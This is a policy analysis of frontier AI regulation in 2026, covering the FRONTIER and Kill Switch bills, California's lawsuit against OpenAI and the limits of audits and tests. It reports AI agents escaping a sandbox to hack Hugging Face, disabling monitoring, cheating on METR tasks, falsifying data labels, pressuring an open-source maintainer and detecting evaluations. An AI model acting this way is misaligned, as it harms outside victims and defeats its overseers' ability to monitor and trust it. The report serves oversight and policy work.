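The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June. That draft would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. In exchange, large developers would have faced independent audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The bill that followed on 23 July scales its duties to the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill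 to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published an outline that reverses much of this. The federal rules would become a minimum standard, and stricter state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

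The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would go further by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. That is about a tenth of daily revenue for a company that takes in $70 billion a year, so the penalties would be far harder to ignore than SB 53's fines.

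Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill probably wouldn't have applied to it. The bill covers systems that companies offer to third parties, and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill in January.

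Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the next Congress. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. With 259 and 56 seats, the Democrats would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, or a bill that Trump will sign. Most Senate bills also need 60 votes to get past a filibuster.

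### Disclosure first, or permission first

California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned and which recommended "trust but verify". Carnegie's report of November 2026 is a guide to putting this into practice. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws later, which they want partly because AI may soon automate its own development. They expect California's early choices, such as how detailed safety frameworks have to be and how officials sort through incident reports, to matter for years.

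Several contributors have a stake in the approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the 2025 California report and has since joined Anthropic. Michael Chen now works at the state office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, works at OpenAI. Carnegie discloses these ties, which don't make the argument wrong.

A bigger problem is that SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. It gives the state documents to review, but no new power to run a test, enter a laboratory or demand the data behind a summary. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The attorney general can sue over a false statement, but first needs evidence that it is false. New York's new office could do more to address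 this, because it can write rules that require additional reports.

Supporters of licensing object that disclosure leaves the decision with the company even when the documents reveal a danger. Amodei's proposed power to block models would change that. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, according to Lau and colleagues. A law granting this power would fill the largest gap in the table of powers. It could also make inspection easier, because a company might have to accept inspectors as a condition of its licence.

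But licensing also has a constitutional problem. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel treated encryption source code as speech and struck down a rule that required a government licence to publish it online. The full court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding. A developer that wanted to publish its model's weights could still make a similar argument. The argument would be much weaker against a rule on what agents may do inside a company's data centre, since running an agent with internet access looks more like conduct than speech.

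## What regulators learned about the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during tests, and officials in the United States and Europe asked the companies to explain. Most of what the public knows about these incidents still comes from the companies, their victims and independent researchers. The main exception is OpenAI's disclosure to California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

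### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. Agents got out and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. CyberScoop reports that they tampered with a dataset so that one of Hugging Face's machines would run their code, then stole cloud credentials. The agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

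The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size, which did most of the agents' work. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist with tasks and to work with other agents, and only a few employees used it. OpenAI never meant to release this model, so a legal duty that begins at release would never have applied to it.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later examined the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), it found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

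Hugging Face detected the attack itself and ended it two days later with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July. It didn't yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

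OpenAI didn't know either. According to the timeline Willison (2026) put together in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face when it read the announcement, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating a break-in to its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some Hugging Face credentials it had found in the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were looking at the same incident.

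About six weeks before the attack, OpenAI had evidence that the sandbox leaked. An internal team saw models reaching the open internet from it in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. These signals did not show that an agent had attacked anyone.

By 29 July, Hugging Face had published an in-depth report, while OpenAI's public account consisted of seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI had promised a fuller account. On 21 July, it announced that its Safety and Security Committee, which can block its releases, would oversee a review with outside advisers (OpenAI, 2026).

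On 26 August, OpenAI published its results in a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published theirs in a 91-page analysis. OpenAI's report contained some unflattering findings, including the missed warnings and the fact that the company's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

OpenAI asked the outside analysts, METR and Redwood, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period starts on the day OpenAI resumed its evaluations, so it leaves out the warnings in May and June. It also ends six days before OpenAI began investigating the break-in to its own systems. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's account of the warnings and the investigation.

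OpenAI's own records may also have gaps. During the internal break-in, the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool that monitors OpenAI's security. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. An investigator would want to check OpenAI's logs against someone else's, although neither fact shows that agents altered the evidence about Hugging Face.

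### How long the public and the victims waited

Each delay in the table runs from the first day of the incident. The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

| Incident | Event | Company aware | Victim or government told | Public told | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, with warning signs from late May | Hugging Face found it first; OpenAI confirmed its role about 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days until OpenAI knew, 10 until it told the public |
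| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September | Later, by the prime minister | 84 days until the government knew |
| Three organisations that Anthropic's models breached | From April | By 30 July | Date unclear | 30 July | 91–120 days for the earliest breach, depending on its date in April |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites | Summer | By late September | By 1 October | Late September | Unclear |

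The incidents differ in severity. OpenAI's agents took non-public data from Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI described its agents' contact with the two US agencies' websites only as unexpected interactions.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the public within a day of understanding what had happened, so nearly all of the delay came before that point. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so it would not have shortened the delay, but better monitoring would have. New York's rule might also have helped if it had been in force and had covered the incident, because its deadline can start running before a company makes a formal finding. Officials could then have argued about whether the alerts in May and June were enough to start it.

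The 84 days in the Australian case are harder to interpret. If OpenAI discovered the breach in early September, its monitoring was poor but it reported promptly. If it knew in July, it waited weeks to tell a government. The most useful fact for an investigator would be when someone at OpenAI first saw evidence of the breach.

The case also shows that victims can't always be relied on to report a breach. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security staff, caught the intruders while they were still active, but the Australian government didn't know about its breach until OpenAI emailed it 12 weeks later.

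The four rows are probably not typical, since they include only incidents that became known. Reuters reports that AI companies have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months afterwards, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Meta has also said one of its systems hacked into places it shouldn't have.

### What California obtained

US states acted first. In August, the Iowa Attorney General led a coalition that demanded transparency from OpenAI. The coalition had 15 members, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. One member, Alabama, later issued a subpoena, which its Attorney General announced on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

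California opened its own investigation into cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, and Bonta announced a subpoena on 30 September as part of that wider inquiry, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information. Bonta sued the company on 16 November.

The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models, which would break California's Unfair Competition Law. It also alleges that the testing itself is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people. No court has tested either claim. Bonta did not base the suit on SB 53, whose definition of a reportable incident is a poor fit for the Hugging Face attack.

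California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says in its fifth paragraph that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. That was more incidents than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

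Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but the others were not necessarily similar attacks. According to IBTimes UK, the company itself reported these cases, and nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. A single incident might be anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to a swarm spending two and a half days inside another company's servers.

A regulator would also need to know how many tests OpenAI ran and when the failures happened. Eighty failures would be rare accidents in a million runs, but in a thousand they would mean that OpenAI could not run such tests safely. If the failures clustered before July, that would suggest OpenAI has since fixed much of the problem.

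The state says OpenAI refused to give it this sort of detail. According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and heavily redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. By that account, the investigation obtained only one new number besides those messages.

OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state points to the Australian breach in response. In a statement to CBS News, Pusateri described the company's work since July as "extensive and transparent" (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

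The two accounts are partly compatible, because OpenAI could have held many briefings and still withheld its incident logs. Bonta's office wanted records of every incident the company knew about.

Pusateri also complained that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has found. The complaint has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have reported break-ins too and California has so far sued only OpenAI. But Bonta said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The Hugging Face attack also involved hundreds of agents and followed weeks of missed warnings. Whether California is treating OpenAI unfairly depends largely on what it finds at Anthropic and how it responds.

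### What the lawsuit could add

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could lead a judge to order OpenAI to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. He said it could also give the state a fuller account of what happened through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

Discovery could be the more valuable of the two for other regulators. Bonta's lawyers could demand the full list of incidents and question employees under oath, and a judge could punish OpenAI for withholding information. But courts often let companies keep trade secrets out of the public record, and Myrow notes that the case may settle before trial. The public might then learn little more than it knows now, even if Bonta's office learned a great deal.

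The total fine depends on how a court counts violations. The state is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total at most $400,000.

Counting misleading statements would produce a much larger sum. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted individual communications. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct.

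A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond to it, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December. In a newsletter on 22 November, Bonta repeated his claim that the company had disregarded red flags, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### The EU's first requests for information

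The EU AI Office began by sending requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to the Swiss news agency AWP. The questions cover copyright and security. Developers of models that the AI Act classes as a systemic risk also received questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

Sources disagree about when the AI Office sent its first requests. The law firm's briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right because his firm represents model developers in their dealings with the office, and 29 August was a Saturday. The office may also have sent its requests in batches.

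OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily gave the AI Office documents before it sent them formal requests. The office judged those documents insufficient, according to Constantin's summary of a Euronews report. It is unclear whether the office asked about the break-ins in its August letters or separately.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not describe the answers. The Commission may know much more than it did in July, but its inquiry has not yet given the public any new facts about the incidents.

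Because the AI Office asks many companies similar questions at the same time, it can compare OpenAI's containment measures with Anthropic's and notice when one company omits something the others report. California can't make these comparisons from its subpoenas to OpenAI. In these cases, however, the companies can argue to the office that the AI Act doesn't cover models they are still testing. A company that takes this view might answer general questions about its precautions but refuse to discuss a particular test.

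Mätzler adds that the office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models. The office could learn through these channels about an incident that no developer had reported.

### The FTC and Congress

An official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Myrow describes the investigation as a response to the Hugging Face attack, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that it began before OpenAI disclosed its role. If Axios is right, the agency was already concerned about the industry, and the attack gave it a concrete case.

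The FTC had published no findings by early December, which is normal because its investigations are confidential and can take years. Like California, it could examine whether companies kept their safety promises. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls. A federal case could also draw on the contrast between that assurance and OpenAI's later admission that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

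METR testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions telling the models how to behave (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). This is useful background to the July attack, because an instruction does not physically prevent an agent from doing anything. But the information came voluntarily from METR, an outside research group.

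### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September, six days after the Australian government received its email, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents in which its agents misbehave. The company promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which incidents fall under it.

Later that month, OpenAI reported that its agents had had contact with US government websites, and in October it reported the disabled monitoring. In November, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI might have published some of this even without the framework, but it was clearly disclosing more than it had in July.

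However, OpenAI had not published the total of more than 80, which the public learned from a lawsuit. Some of those cases may have been trivial or still under review. But a company that intends to disclose incidents of uncertain significance could publish a count, with a line on each incident, and update it as it learns more.

California used several of OpenAI's disclosures as evidence against it, including the reports on disabled monitoring and on supervision. This may make other companies more reluctant to disclose incidents. OpenAI could not have kept the Hugging Face attack secret for long, because the victim had already gone to the police, but it had much more choice about whether to disclose incidents that no outsider had detected.

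Aviation regulators also needed people to report mistakes that nobody else had seen. American pilots who make an unintentional mistake can report it to a confidential system run by NASA. If they do so within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not fine them or suspend their licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. A similar scheme for AI companies could bring in reports of small incidents that officials now never hear about. It might not have protected OpenAI in this case, because California alleges that the company kept testing its models despite knowing that they were dangerous and its safeguards were inadequate.

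## What testing and inspection can and cannot verify

California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models. That allegation is about the company's conduct, so no benchmark score could settle it. Regulators may need to check four kinds of claim, and testing a model helps mainly with claims about what the model can do.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
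| Which models exist | A list of every model and variant, and records of what the company's chips were doing | The company. Cloud suppliers know how much computing it rented, but not necessarily why |
| What a model can do | Results from skilled testers who try to get its best performance, with safeguards off | Outside testers can produce it, if the company gives them access |
| How it behaves outside tests | Logs of real use by staff and customers | The company, and sometimes the victims |
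| Whether the company follows its own procedures | Decision records, alert logs and interviews | The company and its employees |

An audit can mislead even when it is accurate about the model it examines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this can happen, called "portfolio blindness", in which the auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier internal model. For example, even an excellent audit of GPT-5.6 Sol before the July attack on Hugging Face would have missed the internal research model that did most of the agents' work.

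### What each level of access reveals

The argument that auditors need to see inside a model goes back to Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. As far as the public knew at the time, companies had given outside auditors of the leading models little more than the ability to send queries and read the answers. Casper and colleagues compare this to assessing a piece of software without reading its code. They distinguish these kinds of access:

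| Access | What the tester gets | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Dangerous abilities and failures that the tester's questions happen to trigger | Rare failures, and anything the tester didn't think to ask |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | More precise estimates from the same number of queries | Much of how the model reaches its answers |
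| White-box | Weights, activations (the values a model computes while processing an input) and the ability to retrain it | Hidden abilities, and what information the model represents internally | Why the company built it this way, and how staff use it |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, logs and internal test results | Shortcuts in development, and how the company responded to bad results | Anything the company left out of its records |

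Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples in which the model gives conservatives and liberals the same answer. An auditor who can also see the model's activations can check whether the user's politics can be read from them at all. If not, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues admit that these methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet thoroughly analyzed a large model.

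Developers train models not to show harmful abilities. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can find out whether that training removed an ability or only suppressed it.

Giving auditors deeper access to a model increases the risk of leaks, since even word probabilities can reveal details of its architecture. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They add that employees may be a bigger leak risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

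*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about black-box testing. It treats queries as the minimum any audit needs, and points out that they show how a system would really respond, whatever its design. The two papers are compatible, because queries are good at revealing dangerous capabilities, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

The length of an evaluation matters as much as its depth. The EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most outside evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. But during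 a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version tested may be quite different from the one released.

### Measuring what a model can do

Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. Weak elicitation understates ability, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or more attempts. A regulator therefore needs better access to rule out a danger than to demonstrate it.

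Even skilled testers can fail to get a usable measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

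Sol kept cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
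|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

None of these rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure understates Sol's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for finding loopholes, which is a different skill from programming. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. If a law imposed extra duties on models with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would be exempt under the usual rule and covered under the other two.

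METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, so it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it. From these, it concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

OpenAI could also legally stop METR from publishing risk conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

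Scoring choices like these are harder to challenge when the test is secret. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, sets up a classified assessment of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch the agency's mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres with secure facilities as independent assessors, which would allow a second opinion without publishing the test.

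### What UK AISI found in 122 runs

A public tester with good access can discover behaviour nobody was looking for. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing hacking skills. UK AISI ran a challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity.

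In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, most of them part of one sustained line of activity. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI has found no resulting harm outside the test.

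Seventeen of the actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two in one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI identified no such action in the remaining 44 runs, which used five other models.

These rates don't measure how the models behave for ordinary customers, who can't switch the filters off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem solvable only by going beyond the agent's intended scope. But that mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

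UK AISI could make the discovery because it ran the agents on its own machines, which let it search the full transcripts, including those from runs that had raised no alarm. A regulator who received only a summary from the developer could not have done this.

The incident also shows that testing can be dangerous. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and UK AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. It had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. It stopped every run within about an hour of discovering the problem. It is now adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

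### How much a clean result proves

Most tests of a model's behaviour produce few failures or none, and it is easy to read too much into a zero. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean result at the 95% confidence level, set this equal to 0.05:

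(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. If customers used the model a million times under the same conditions, it could fail 10,000 times. Testers would need about 30,000 clean runs to bring that limit down to 100 failures.

A small sample of test runs can easily miss a rare problem. When Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If the true rate was 0.17%, a tester who stopped after 300 runs would have had a 60% chance of seeing no falsified labels.

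The 3/n rule also relies on assumptions that AI tests often break, such as independence between runs. In UK AISI's July evaluation, an agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts it had created. When runs can influence each other, 122 runs provide less information than 122 independent trials would.

The runs must also resemble the situations that the regulator cares about. In another version of Apollo's task, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate on that task is probably below 0.015%. But that bound applies only to one simulated task with one kind of warning, and another 20,000 runs would not show how often Astra fails on a different task.

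### When a model can tell it is being tested

The most serious problem for the 3/n rule is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises a share, a, of its tests and never fails those. If it fails with probability p whenever it believes the situation is real, testers will see a failure rate of only (1 − a)p. The upper limit on p then rises from 3/n to 3/[n(1 − a)]. After 300 clean runs, this gives:

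| Share of tests the model recognises | Highest failure rate in real use still consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | About 100% |

If a model recognises every test as a test, passing them doesn't show how it behaves in real use, no matter how many tests are run.

Testers can't simply correct for a model's awareness of being tested, because they don't know how often it recognises a test. They can count how often it mentions in its reasoning that it might be in one, but it may also notice without writing it down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines this possibility with a model that researchers built to produce a marker in response to signs of testing. The model produced the marker more often when told it was being evaluated, and almost never when told it was not. The experiment shows that behaviour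 can depend on such cues, but not how often this happens in commercial models.

Apollo's results for Astra are hard to interpret for this reason. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, compared with 17 in 10,000 for Astra, but Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Apollo had only three days for its tests. According to OpenAI, it concluded that the low rates were not "substantial evidence" about whether Astra is aligned. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

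Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. After its July incident, UK AISI built a simulation of difficult hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left available by accident. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and was sometimes right. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can get hurt, the test overstates the danger. UK AISI is still investigating, and notes that in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before going out of scope.

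One remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to models, and had Astra and Sol each produce the next step in a simulated workspace. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Another model, asked to pick the real record from a pair, chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Even so, Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these simulations, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. An outside tester can't easily repeat this, because only the company has the original tasks.

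White-box access offers another possible remedy. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that adjusting the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, made it worse at telling tests from real use, while random adjustments of the same size did not. The model's general accuracy fell only modestly. It is unclear how well this would work on a frontier model. In the study of the marker-producing model, adjusting activations was less effective than changing the instructions.

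### Reading a model's reasoning

If test results can't show what a model would do outside a test, a regulator might look for signs of deception in the model's chain of thought, as OpenAI's monitors do. But this method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI reports a substantial drop in how well a monitor can tell from Astra's reasoning what the model is doing.

OpenAI tested monitors that saw different parts of the same transcripts. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and often left out evidence the monitors needed. Monitors that saw everything also did worse on Astra, while those that saw only actions did better.

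A drop in readable reasoning matters most for misbehaviour that looks innocent from the outside. An agent's actions show that it deleted a database, but if it deliberately does badly on a safety test, the result looks just like an honest failure, and its reasoning may be the only evidence of intent. Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. UK AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

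The findings are limited because they come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text. It released the model despite the findings, partly because Astra respected restrictions more often than Sol in alignment tests. But evaluation awareness weakens those tests too, so the case for release relies on evidence that is hard to interpret while another kind of evidence gets weaker.

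OpenAI doesn't know what caused the change, though it is fairly confident that Astra's architecture did not make the model better at controlling its written reasoning. Outside experts are concerned about the architecture for another reason. Its "looped" design can do more processing internally before the model writes anything. Several researchers told Fortune (2026) that other companies might copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable. OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned, but the system card doesn't give the limit.

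METR sees a related difficulty with models that appear to behave well. It found Sol's open cheating oddly reassuring, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse tendencies. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR would have to ask whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests can't answer that question, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

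### Checking claims without exposing secrets

Claims about a company's procedures are easier to check, because auditors in other industries have long experience with records and interviews. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels, and give rough estimates of the costs.

| Level | What the auditor does | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests one system for a few weeks and largely trusts the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models | $300,000–600,000 |
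| 2 | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, reading decision records and interviewing staff | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Watches all major training runs and decisions over several years | Very sophisticated deception, compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Verifies continuously, on the assumption that the company may cheat | Entirely new methods of deception | Several million dollars a year |

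At level 2, an auditor could have checked whether OpenAI followed its procedures after the June alert that failed to stop its evaluation. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a company with OpenAI's computing budget, though it might be for a public testing body. The harder problem is that levels 3 and 4 rely on technology that is not ready. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, but thought large investments might make level 3 possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027.

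Several methods could let outsiders check a company's claims without taking its secrets away:

| Method | What it could verify | What anyone has demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces to a model on the developer's servers | Abilities and some internal workings | Works for queries and some fine-tuning. Full white-box access this way is still a research problem |
| Secure rooms at the developer's offices | Almost anything about a model or its records | Routine in other industries. In early 2024, AI had no widespread norms for secure audits |
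| Secure enclaves, protected hardware that keeps each side's material private | A model's performance on a confidential test | A pilot with Anthropic and UK AISI, on small systems that were not in commercial use |
| Compute accounting | Which large training runs took place | Technically difficult; most audits would have to trust the company's figures |
| Tamper-evident records from chips | Whether the computing records are true | Not feasible for a frontier developer in January 2026 |

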